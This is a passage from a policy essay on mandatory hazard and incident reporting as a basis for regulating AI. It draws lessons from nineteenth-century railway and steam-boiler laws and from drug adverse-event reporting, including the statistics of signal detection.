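# Hazard Reporting as a Basis for Regulating AI: Lessons from Earlier Technologies

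## What regulators need to know about a new technology, and why its makers know it first

Hazard reporting is a form of regulation in which the law requires the people who build or run a technology to tell a public authority about its dangers, including accidents, near misses, defects and worrying test results. Railway companies came under such duties in the nineteenth century. Drug makers, airlines, nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers followed in the twentieth, and since 2023 several governments have written similar duties for artificial intelligence. A mandatory reporting law specifies a reporting trigger, which is the event or finding that starts the duty, and sets a deadline for the report. The laws differ a great deal in what must be reported and by whom, but the reason for them is much the same. An authority that has to decide whether a machine, a medicine or a piece of software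 is too dangerous rarely discovers the danger by itself, and learns of it from the firm or, failing that, after people have been harmed.

### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a property or condition that could cause harm, whether or not anything has yet gone wrong. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it, and a near miss is an incident that ended without harm. However, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Some definitions cover only events after a model's release, some leave out near misses, and one includes events in which an AI system did some good.

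Wei and Heim's own scheme has four stages, which an invented example can illustrate. A company trains a language model, and some weeks before release its testers find that the model can write working code for breaking into hospital computers. That capability is a hazard. The company then releases the model without a filter to refuse such requests, which turns the hazard into what Wei and Heim call a situation, because it is now in an environment where it can hurt someone. A month later a criminal uses the model to write an attack on a hospital, and the hospital's security software catches it. This is a near miss, and a typical one, since somebody else's precaution prevented the harm rather than the model's own behaviour. Another criminal attacks a hospital with older software. The hospital loses its records and surgeons cancel operations, which makes this a harm event.

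Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" because they are conditions, and reserve "incident" for near misses and harm events. These stages do not correspond exactly to the stages of a product's development and release, so an incident can happen during training or testing, before any customer has the model.

More people know about a danger as it moves through these stages. At first, only the company's testers know. Once the model is public, outside researchers can test it for the dangerous capability, if they think to look for it. The hospital that blocks the attack knows it was attacked but probably doesn't know which model wrote the code, while the company may have the conversation in its logs without knowing that a hospital was the target. After the harm event, the newspapers know. Safety-critical information is what a regulator needs to judge the danger at any of these stages,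 and it includes capabilities, test results, defects and safeguards as well as incidents and near misses.

Near misses matter because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for each event that causes harm. Both figures come from medicine, and the hospital study counts only reported incidents, so neither can be used as an estimate for AI. But AI regulators probably have the same reason to collect near misses, which is that waiting for disasters would leave them few cases to learn from.

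### Where the information is

A regulator can study for itself how a pollutant moves through groundwater or how often people fall ill, but much of what it needs to know is inside businesses, where it is harder to study. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) lists the information a regulator needs as the size and likelihood of the harm, its causes, what a firm could do differently, and the consequences of each possible rule. After a run of blowouts in Firestone tyres, for instance, the American road-safety regulator had to work out how far heat, underinflation, tyre design and vehicle design were each to blame, since each cause pointed to a different remedy.

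Firms gain such knowledge through their ordinary work, from tests, from complaints, or from understanding the product better than anyone else. Coglianese and colleagues treat it as generally accepted that tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about those of vinyl chloride, decades before government did or could have. Customers also tend to report problems to the seller. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26%, and to a government agency 10%.

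David Kessler, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1990s, at first tried to do without the tobacco industry's help. He asked one of the agency's laboratories to show that cigarettes on the market contained added nicotine. The chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. Kessler then had his staff find current and former tobacco employees, one of whom confirmed that the technology to make nicotine-free tobacco existed.

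AI fits this pattern, although the developers who know first don't necessarily know much. According to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), private companies hold most of the information about how models perform after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. But the Stanford brief also says that models keep surprising their own developers after release.

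### Why a firm keeps quiet

A firm that discloses a danger may face lawsuits, lose sales, invite stricter rules and reveal something useful to its rivals. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as customers, neighbours and a regulator that can now write a better rule. Other firms bear some of the burden too, because a rule based on one company's data will usually bind the whole industry. Silence therefore protects a firm from new rules only if the other firms also stay silent. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two firms. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

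| | B keeps quiet | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A reveals | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

If both keep quiet, each gets 10, the best either can do, and neither gains by talking alone. But silence is risky, because a firm that stays quiet while its rival talks gets nothing. On these numbers, a firm does better to talk if it thinks the chance of its rival talking is above one in four. Coglianese and colleagues then change the payoffs so that B earns 11 by talking alone, perhaps because B can meet a new rule more cheaply than A can. Now B talks whatever A does. A expects this and talks too, so A gets 4 and B gets 6, both less than if they had kept quiet.

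S.C. Johnson Wax was in B's position. In the 1970s, aerosol makers tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, until Johnson announced that it would remove chlorofluorocarbons from all its products. Johnson had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its products, so a ban would hurt its competitors more. The announcement also showed officials that a ban was feasible.

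Regulators can look for firms like Johnson, or for employees whose interests differ from their employer's. Where they find none, they can create an incentive by penalising firms that withhold information, lightening the burden on firms that help, or credibly threatening to regulate anyway. A former executive of a large American retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after the firm cooperated with regulators, competitors sometimes tried to hold up its new construction. Partly because of such retaliation, Coglianese and colleagues favour informal contacts and some secrecy. They also doubt that compulsion alone is enough. An agency can demand only what the legislature lets it demand, and it has to know what to ask for. A firm under orders tends to provide only what the agency requested.

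That is a serious objection to reporting laws. A standing duty to report specified events partly answers it, because makers must report those events even if no official thinks to ask about them. However, someone must still work out in advance which events should trigger a report.

### Why a firm may prefer not to find out

In the game above, the firms already know the danger. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) argues that firms often have good reasons not to learn of it, which is a harder problem to fix. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, she points out that long-term safety tests are expensive and seldom clear a product completely. Buyers cannot check a safety claim, so a good result does little for sales, while a bad result brings regulation and lawsuits.

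Wagner argues that American environmental law makes this worse. Most of it does not require firms to investigate how their activities affect health or the environment, and a firm that volunteers bad news is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. In one of her examples, landowners who suspect heavy contamination may keep the land and leave the soil untested because the federal clean-up law could make them liable.

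Wagner reports that in 1984 more than 38,000 toxic substances in commerce, about 80% of the total, had never been tested for toxicity. In the late 1990s, the manufacturers' own trade association estimated that a third of the chemicals with the highest production volumes lacked basic safety data. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated about half, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, 71%. These figures are old, and they don't show by themselves that anyone chose to remain ignorant. Wagner grants that the complexity of natural systems explains some of the ignorance, but she blames industry for much of the rest because research moves much faster in fields where it promises private profit.

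A reporting law that requires a firm to disclose the hazards it finds, but not to look for them, gives the firm another reason not to look.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing adds to the difficulty. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, factories and livelihoods depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about AI, use the early internet to argue that early design and policy choices create lasting path dependencies. Stanford HAI cites social media as a warning, because platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers were largely unaware of the risks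 until crises such as the one over mental health.

Collingridge advised favoring technologies and decisions that stay easy to reverse. Reporting laws instead help regulators learn of an effect sooner, but only once somebody has noticed it.

### Learning and accountability

Legislators want reports to support both learning and accountability. Learning means that engineers, firms and officials study what went wrong and change the product or procedure before it happens again. Accountability means that whoever caused the harm has to put it right or pay a penalty, and that the prospect of this deters others. A government can reasonably want both, but Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both, because the two aims often call for opposite designs.

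A reporting system built for learning needs many candid reports, including reports of minor incidents from the people who made the mistakes. Those people stay silent if a report can get them fired or be used in court. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery in litigation. Systems built for learning therefore tend to offer confidentiality and some form of safe harbour, a promise to reduce the penalties for people or firms that report in good faith. A system built for accountability needs names, evidence that an investigator can follow up, and consequences. Anonymity makes all of these harder to achieve, and the threat of consequences leads firms to write less down.

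Accountability can still reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty to report deterred careless practice. If so, the laws reduced harm whether or not anyone learned from the reports.

The choice of aim affects nearly every other decision about a reporting system. Wei and Heim sort these decisions into seven dimensions.

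| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments; the recipient may be a regulator, another public body or a private organisation |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, or security |
| Stage of the danger | Hazard, situation, near miss, or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
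| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with other bodies, public disclosure, audit, or regulatory action |

Mandatory reporting systems usually cover events that cause severe harm and send the reports to a regulator. Near-miss systems are mostly voluntary, and Wei and Heim find agreement in the literature they review that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. They suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may have to run separate systems.

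### The argument for reporting laws

Legislators have begun to apply this thinking to AI. By November 2025, on the count of Wei and Heim (2026) in the conference version of their paper, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Noam Kolt and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, report safety-critical information more broadly. The case for such laws rests on four premises:

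1. Regulators lack the information they need to judge the dangers of a new technology.
2. Voluntary disclosure supplies too little of it.
3. Mandatory reports yield knowledge that a regulator can use.
4. AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for all this to hold for it as well.

Companies' economic incentives to stay silent support the claim about voluntary disclosure but do not settle it, since S.C. Johnson did speak up and some voluntary schemes receive many reports. Wei and Heim think competition between AI developers may inhibit sharing, and they note that developers have been reluctant to release technical details of their models.

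The claim about usable knowledge can also fail in other ways. Under-reporting, the share of reportable events that never reach the authority, may be large and is hard to measure. A count of reports also means little without a denominator, the amount of use (miles, doses, flights, model runs) needed to calculate a rate. The wording of the reporting duty can also let companies withhold information. When the American road-safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults. Some of the state breach laws that Kesari studied exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid disclosing breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

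Only a comparison with the older technologies can test the premise that AI is similar to them. Wei and Heim already see differences. General-purpose models can do harm in many industries at once, and their failures are probabilistic, so a developer cannot simply patch them like a security hole. Wei and Heim also leave open whether another form of oversight would achieve the same ends better, because they did not fully compare costs and benefits.

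## Railways and steam boilers: the first accident-reporting laws, 1838 to 1900

Governments gained early experience of regulating through accident reports with railways and steam boilers, and this history is a first test of whether such reports give regulators useful knowledge. In the 1830s railways were new, and steamboat boilers were bursting on American rivers for reasons their operators did not understand. The British Parliament began by collecting accident figures from railway companies, while the US Congress began by paying for experiments on boilers.

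### The railway returns of 1840 and 1842

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to report accidents only when the Board of Trade, the department that oversaw the railways, asked them to. The Board could demand returns of all accidents that caused personal injury, along with figures for passenger and goods traffic. A company that wilfully failed to deliver them within thirty days faced a fine of £20 a day, and an officer who wilfully made a false return committed a misdemeanour. The Board could also send inspectors to examine lines, stations and engines. Anyone who had been a director or officer of a railway company within the past year could not be appointed as an inspector.

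For 1841, the Board's railway officers counted 29 accidents from causes beyond the passengers' control, in which 24 people died (their report is reproduced on The Peel Web, a history site). The last five months of 1840 alone had produced 28 such accidents, so the officers concluded that they had become much rarer. They also listed 60 accidents to railway staff, with 28 deaths, but warned that this list was incomplete because the Board had not asked companies for accidents "not of a public nature". The Board could have asked for these too, because the Act allowed it to request reports of every injury.

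The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* added a standing duty to notify the Board within 48 hours of any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. A company that failed to do so could forfeit £5 a day. The Board could also demand returns of serious accidents "whether attended with personal Injury or not", so it could collect reports of near misses. Parliament made those returns privileged and barred every court from using them as evidence, so a company could report a derailment without the report being used against it in court.

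One clause of the 1842 Act covered accidents that had not happened yet. If an embankment seemed about to slip, a company could enter a neighbour's land to shore it up without first asking the Board, but it had to report the "apprehended Accident" within 48 hours.

If an inspector reported that opening a new line would endanger the public, the Board could postpone the opening for up to a month at a time, for as long as he kept reporting the danger. Neither Act gave inspectors a general power to order improvements on a line already carrying passengers.

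### Publicity without the power to give orders

By the 1850s the Board of Trade was sorting railway deaths by their circumstances. Its general report on accidents in 1856 recorded 112 deaths among people who were neither passengers nor railway staff. Of these, 67 were trespassers and 28 died at level crossings, two groups that call for different precautions.

Inspectors were also investigating accidents without clear authority to do so. They held inquiries into staff accidents as early as 1858, according to The National Archives' *Railway Inspectorate; RI Series Files*, but gained a statutory power to investigate only through Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*. That Act also widened the reporting triggers. A company now had to notify the Board of:

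- any accident that killed or injured anyone at all, which included staff;
- any collision involving a passenger train;
- any derailment of all or part of a passenger train;
- any other kind of accident likely to kill or injure, if the Board had named it in an order.

The duty to report collisions and derailments applied even when no one was hurt. The company had to send notice by the earliest practicable post, or by telegraph for any class of accident the Board chose, and could be fined £20 for each failure to do so.

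An inspector could then enter the company's premises, summon and question its employees, and demand its papers. After a serious accident, the Board could order a formal investigation in open court, with witnesses under oath. It used this power after the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879, according to *Relevant legislation* (2026), a guide to the laws behind that inquiry. Every inquiry had to produce a report on the causes, which the Board had to publish.

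However, the same Act forbade inspectors to exercise "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". On an existing line, an inspector could name the signal that would have prevented a collision, but he could not make the company install it. He had to rely on pressure from passengers, newspapers and members of Parliament, who could all read his recommendations. A company that ignored him risked a second accident after the remedy had been published. The Board had more power over new work, because the 1871 Act extended inspection before opening to new stations, junctions and additional lines.

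It is hard to tell how much publicity alone influenced the companies. Parliament added more reporting requirements in the *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, &c.) 1873*, which covered the equipment and operation of the lines as well as deaths on them. Parliament didn't give the Board power to order the main safety improvements until 1889.

### Continuous brakes

A continuous brake acts along the whole train, whereas older trains relied on separate brakes on the engine and in the guards' vans. In June 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, the crew of a stalled excursion train uncoupled its rear carriages on a slope. The train's brake did not hold carriages cut off from the engine, so they ran back into the train behind. According to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the present British rail regulator, the disaster killed 80 people and injured 260, and the inquiry into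 it brought about the law on brakes.

Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* on 30 August, less than three months after the accident. The Board could now order a company to fit continuous brakes on its passenger trains. It could also order the block system, which keeps two trains out of the same section of line, and the interlocking of points and signals, which stops a signalman from setting them in conflict.

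Parliament required a brake that acted instantaneously when the driver or guards applied it, and that applied itself if its connection along the train failed. It also had to work on every vehicle, be in daily use, and be made of durable materials that were easy to maintain. The self-applying requirement directly addressed the failure at Armagh. Parliament wrote this specification in under three months, which suggests that engineers had largely agreed on what a good brake was before the disaster, and that what had been missing was a legal duty to fit one. If a company disobeyed an order, the Act let the Board take the company to the Railway and Canal Commission.

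The 1889 Act also required companies to report a hazard: long working hours. They had to send the Board periodic returns of staff responsible for the safety of trains or passengers who worked more than a set number of hours at a stretch, whether or not an accident had resulted.

### Why steamboat boilers burst

Americans often heard about boiler explosions, but for years nobody had a sound explanation of them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that some 3,270 people died in steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848. Steamboat men knew that explosions were linked to low water in the boiler, but they did not know why. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level then fell,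 and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians consider the payment the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry.

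The team disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also found that the more water it injected into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam, the further the pressure fell. This contradicted another theory, that such water caused explosions by flashing into vapour at enormous pressure. The experiments also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. The team also reported on the weaknesses of the gauges then in use, on metal plugs that melt when a boiler overheats, and on the quality of boiler iron.

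These findings reached few of the people who needed them. The Institute published them in its journal, but only 500 separate copies were printed, and Langlois and colleagues found the same confusion about causes in the debates of the following decade. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new report with long abstracts of the experiments, and 10,000 copies were printed. People knew from newspapers that boilers burst, but most could learn why only after the experiments had been run and enough copies of the results had been printed.

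### The steamboat Acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress first legislated on steamboat safety after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) required a boiler inspection every six months but did not require anyone to report accidents. Congress relied on liability instead. In a lawsuit, a boiler explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for ten years.

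Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. The inspector's only pay for the work was a five-dollar fee from the owner for each inspection, and the Act gave him no test to apply. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had little money to pay damages. In 1843, Congress asked examiners to report whether hydrostatic pressure was the best test of a boiler. In a hydrostatic test, the inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps it above working pressure, so that a weak boiler fails without a blast of steam.

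The law of August 1852 required that test every year on passenger steamers, at one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers. Congress also required a water supply that worked while the boat was stopped, and set up a paid inspection service that licensed engineers and pilots. Engineers, pilots and mates had to report every defect in the hull or steam apparatus to the inspectors. They also had to report, at the earliest opportunity, any accident that seriously damaged the vessel and might endanger life, and an engineer or pilot who failed to report lost his licence.

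The British railway Acts placed the duty to report on the company, whereas the 1852 Act placed it on individuals who had their own livelihoods to protect and were likely to see a cracked plate first. It also required the supervising inspectors to collect evidence on why boilers exploded from people with practical experience, and the Treasury Secretary to report that evidence to Congress and recommend further laws.

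### What changed after 1852

Langlois and colleagues calculated yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860, relative to the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages of these rates.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

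The rate was already falling before Congress passed either Act, so Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation that allowed for the downward trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They found no effect from the 1838 Act, but the 1852 Act was associated with a clear further drop in explosions and deaths. Had the earlier trend continued, they would have expected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but the actual figure was 2.2. By 1860 the expected figure had fallen to 3.7, and the actual figure was again 2.2. On these figures, the 1852 Act largely sped up an improvement that was already under way.

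Other changes may explain part of the drop. Shortly before 1852, many boats acquired the "doctor pump", which fed the boiler even at the dock. Glass water gauges became practical at about the same time, and wrought iron replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers. Ownership also became more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to supervise their engineers. Of the Act's provisions, Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test. Since Congress introduced the test, the licences and the duty to report together, the figures cannot show the effect of reporting alone.

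They also suggest that federal research and its publication may have mattered more than the regulation. Their equations support this only weakly, because they found no significant drop when they tested for one starting in 1850, just after the large printing. But knowledge that spread slowly from boat to boat might not produce a sudden drop.

The calculation was possible only because economic historians estimated the river traffic more than a century later. For railways, Parliament had asked for traffic figures in 1840, in the same returns as the accidents.

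### The Boiler Explosions Act 1882

British factory boilers went without a reporting law for much longer. When an explosion killed someone, a coroner held an inquest, and sometimes an engineer gave evidence. William Fairbairn repeatedly gave such evidence, according to his biography on Electric Scotland, and traced explosions to weak or defective boilers. After an explosion killed fourteen people in Bolton, the jury asked for his report to be sent to the Home Secretary with a view to legislation. But in the Commons debate of 22 February 1882, a member pointed out that there was no inquiry if nobody had died, and in the debate of 2 March another speaker complained that many coroners called no expert.

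The Boiler Explosions Act 1882 required a boiler's owner or user to notify the Board of Trade of any explosion within 24 hours, whether or not it hurt anyone, and set a fine of up to £20 for failing to do so. The notice had to state which part of the boiler had failed, the working pressure, and who had last inspected or insured the boiler. The Act exempted household boilers, boilers in Crown service or on certified steamships, and explosions that the mining laws already covered.

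The Board could then send one or more "competent and independent" engineers to conduct a preliminary inquiry, an idea revived in recent proposals for investigating AI incidents. It could follow their inquiry with a formal investigation in open court by at least one engineer and one lawyer, and it had to publish the findings either way. Joseph Chamberlain, who ran the Board, had spoken in the Commons of a preliminary inquiry into every explosion, but the Act let the Board decide when to hold one.

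The inquiries also had consequences, unlike the privileged railway returns of 1842, because the court could make anyone it had summoned pay the costs. In a *Report to Board of Trade* on how the law was working, Moggridge recorded that the courts blamed people connected with the boiler in three of four formal investigations and ordered costs totalling £780. He also covered boilers that no competent person had inspected for several years before they burst.

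That information served one of the bill's purposes, to push owners into joining the voluntary associations that inspected boilers. Lord Derby told the House of Lords in May 1882 that nearly all explosions came from bad boilers, and if he was right, regular inspection could have prevented most of them. The Board's yearly statistics of explosions began with the law in 1882, so they cannot show whether the law reduced explosions.

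The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1890* extended the reporting requirement to boilers on British ships. The *Notice of Accidents Act 1894* extended it to accidents in a range of other employments and required the employer's notice to give the probable cause. The *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act, 1900* required railways to report injuries to their staff on connecting lines and sidings that did not belong to any railway company.

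## Medicines: finding unknown harms in reports from doctors and manufacturers, from 1937

Railway inspectors and boiler engineers investigated accidents they knew had happened, but it is often unclear whether a medicine has harmed anyone. Patients are already ill, so a doctor whose patient dies after taking a new drug usually can't tell whether the drug or the disease was to blame. Drug regulators therefore had to learn from large numbers of reports that individually proved very little. The two disasters that led to drug reporting laws were exceptions, because the harm was so sudden or so strange that doctors noticed it themselves.

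### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell it as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. Medical journals had already published evidence that diethylene glycol damaged the kidneys. The company sent out 633 shipments of the liquid.

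On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product was killing patients. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard three days later, from a doctor in New York. When its inspectors reached the manufacturer, Massengill, they found that the company already knew. It had sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without saying that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, stronger message.

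The FDA had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous. It could act only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and Massengill's did not, which made the label false. Ballentine writes that the FDA could not have forced the product's recovery if Massengill had called it a "solution". Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and with local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. According to *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), those six gallons killed 105 people.

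The search also showed how unreliable reports can be when the person reporting may be blamed. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five patients and that none had died, when in fact four of his patients had. The inspector asked around town, followed one dead man's sister to the man's grave, and found a bottle with the doctor's label on it.

A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years. The public outcry led Congress to pass it, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but they did not yet have to report what happened to patients afterwards.

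### Thalidomide and the reforms of the 1960s

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked it to babies born with severely shortened or missing limbs. By then the drug had harmed thousands of children. The two doctors could make the connection because such defects are normally so rare that even a few cases stood out. Doctors would have had little reason to suspect thalidomide if it had instead caused a modest rise in a common birth defect.

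Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate. She had also read a British doctor's letter in a medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and she asked the company about it. The approval law kept thalidomide off the market partly because a doctor in Britain, where it was already on sale, had reported a harm other than birth defects.

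Ballentine credits the 1938 Act with sparing Americans a disaster like those in Germany and England. The narrow escape led Congress to pass another pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962. It required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report adverse effects to the FDA after approval.

Companies in Britain had been free to sell new medicines without official safety review before the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs. In 1964 the committee launched the Yellow Card scheme, which let doctors report suspected side effects on a yellow card. Reporting was voluntary and confidential, and doctors did not have to prove that the drug was to blame. Most countries with a drug regulator now combine a legal duty on manufacturers to report with largely voluntary reports from doctors and patients.

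### What manufacturers must report today

The American rules differ before and after a drug is approved. In the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, *IND safety reporting* covers drugs in clinical trials and *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* covers approved drugs. The table lists the main duties, with deadlines in calendar days.

| Stage | What the company must report to the FDA | Deadline |
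|---|---|---|
| Trials | An unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 days after first receiving the information |
| Trials | Any other suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies |
| Trials | Findings from other studies, animals or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people | 15 days after deciding that they qualify |
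| Trials | A clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies |
| After approval | Any adverse event that is serious and unexpected | 15 days after first receiving the information |
| After approval | Most other adverse events | Every quarter for three years, then every year |

An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if doctors had to intervene to prevent one of these. For an approved drug, an event is unexpected if the label does not list it or lists only a milder or less specific form. If the label mentions only hepatitis, for example, the company must report the death of liver tissue as unexpected.

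During a trial, a company must report an event as a suspected reaction only if some evidence suggests the drug caused it. One case of severe liver injury may be enough, because such injuries are uncommon and often caused by drugs. One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients is not enough, so the company has to compare the treated group with a control group to see whether heart attacks are more frequent in the treated group. After approval, there is usually no control group. The company must then report to the FDA every serious, unexpected event it learns of in ordinary use, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, and the FDA can look for patterns.

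The duty to report animal and laboratory findings is a duty to report hazards. If a drug causes cancer in rats, the company has to tell the FDA and every doctor running a trial of it, even if no patient has fallen ill.

Both rules state that a report is not an admission that the drug did harm. This protects companies less than the British railway law of 1842, which kept accident returns out of court. A company that fails to keep records or report on an approved drug can lose the drug's approval and the right to sell it.

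### From reports to a signal

A report about an approved drug is an unverified account of something that happened to a patient who took it. People who fill in the FDA's form give the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines and medical history, and whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient restarted it. If it did both, the drug is much more likely to be the cause. But a large regulator receives far too many reports to begin by reading each one closely. The database that the European Medicines Agency runs for the European Union received nearly 1.8 million in 2025, including follow-ups, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

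Regulators therefore use statistics to decide where to look first. One of the simplest measures, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares how often a particular harm appears among reports on one drug with how often it appears among reports on other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed it on Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

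Suppose a regulator has 400 reports on a new drug, 20 of which mention liver failure. It also has 20,000 reports on all other drugs, and 200 of those mention liver failure.

| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 19,800 | 20,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/400) / (200/20,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

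The share of reports that mention liver failure is therefore five times as large for the new drug as for other drugs. If the shares were equal, the regulator would expect about 4 reports of liver failure for the new drug instead of 20.

A high ratio can be a fluke when there are few reports. Evans and colleagues therefore called a result a signal only if there were at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected from chance alone, and it is about 59 in this example.

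The method produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998 when tried on the 15 recently launched drugs with the most reports in Britain. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method picks up real ones. Another 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation.

### Why the ratio is neither a risk nor proof

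Patients cannot learn from the PRR how likely the new drug is to cause liver failure. The PRR is calculated from reports, and the regulator may not know how many people took the drug. With the same 20 cases and the same PRR of 5, the rate would be 1 in 5,000 if 100,000 people took the drug and 1 in 100,000 if two million did.

Reports unrelated to liver failure also change the ratio. Suppose newspapers publish a story linking the new drug to nausea, and doctors send in 600 more reports of nausea. Liver failure is now in 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%, and the PRR falls from 5 to 2, although the drug is as dangerous to the liver as before. A notorious older drug can also hide the signal. If it adds 800 reports of liver failure to the comparison group, the new drug's PRR drops to about 1.

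A high ratio also does not show that the drug caused the harm. Doctors may prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing, or may report liver trouble more readily because they have read a warning about it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to these methods, treats the results as hypotheses that need further investigation. However, Fusaroli and colleagues (2024) report that almost 75% of published studies of this kind contain some form of spin, such as overstated conclusions.

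After the statistical analysis, experts read the case reports and look for other evidence. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, some of which came from the scientific literature rather than the database. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 of them validated by the agency and 27 by member states. For about 85% of the 60, the evidence included reports from the database.

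### How many reactions go unreported

All of this depends on a doctor or patient deciding to report. A manufacturer cannot pass on a case it never hears about, so even a strict legal duty on manufacturers depends partly on voluntary reports.

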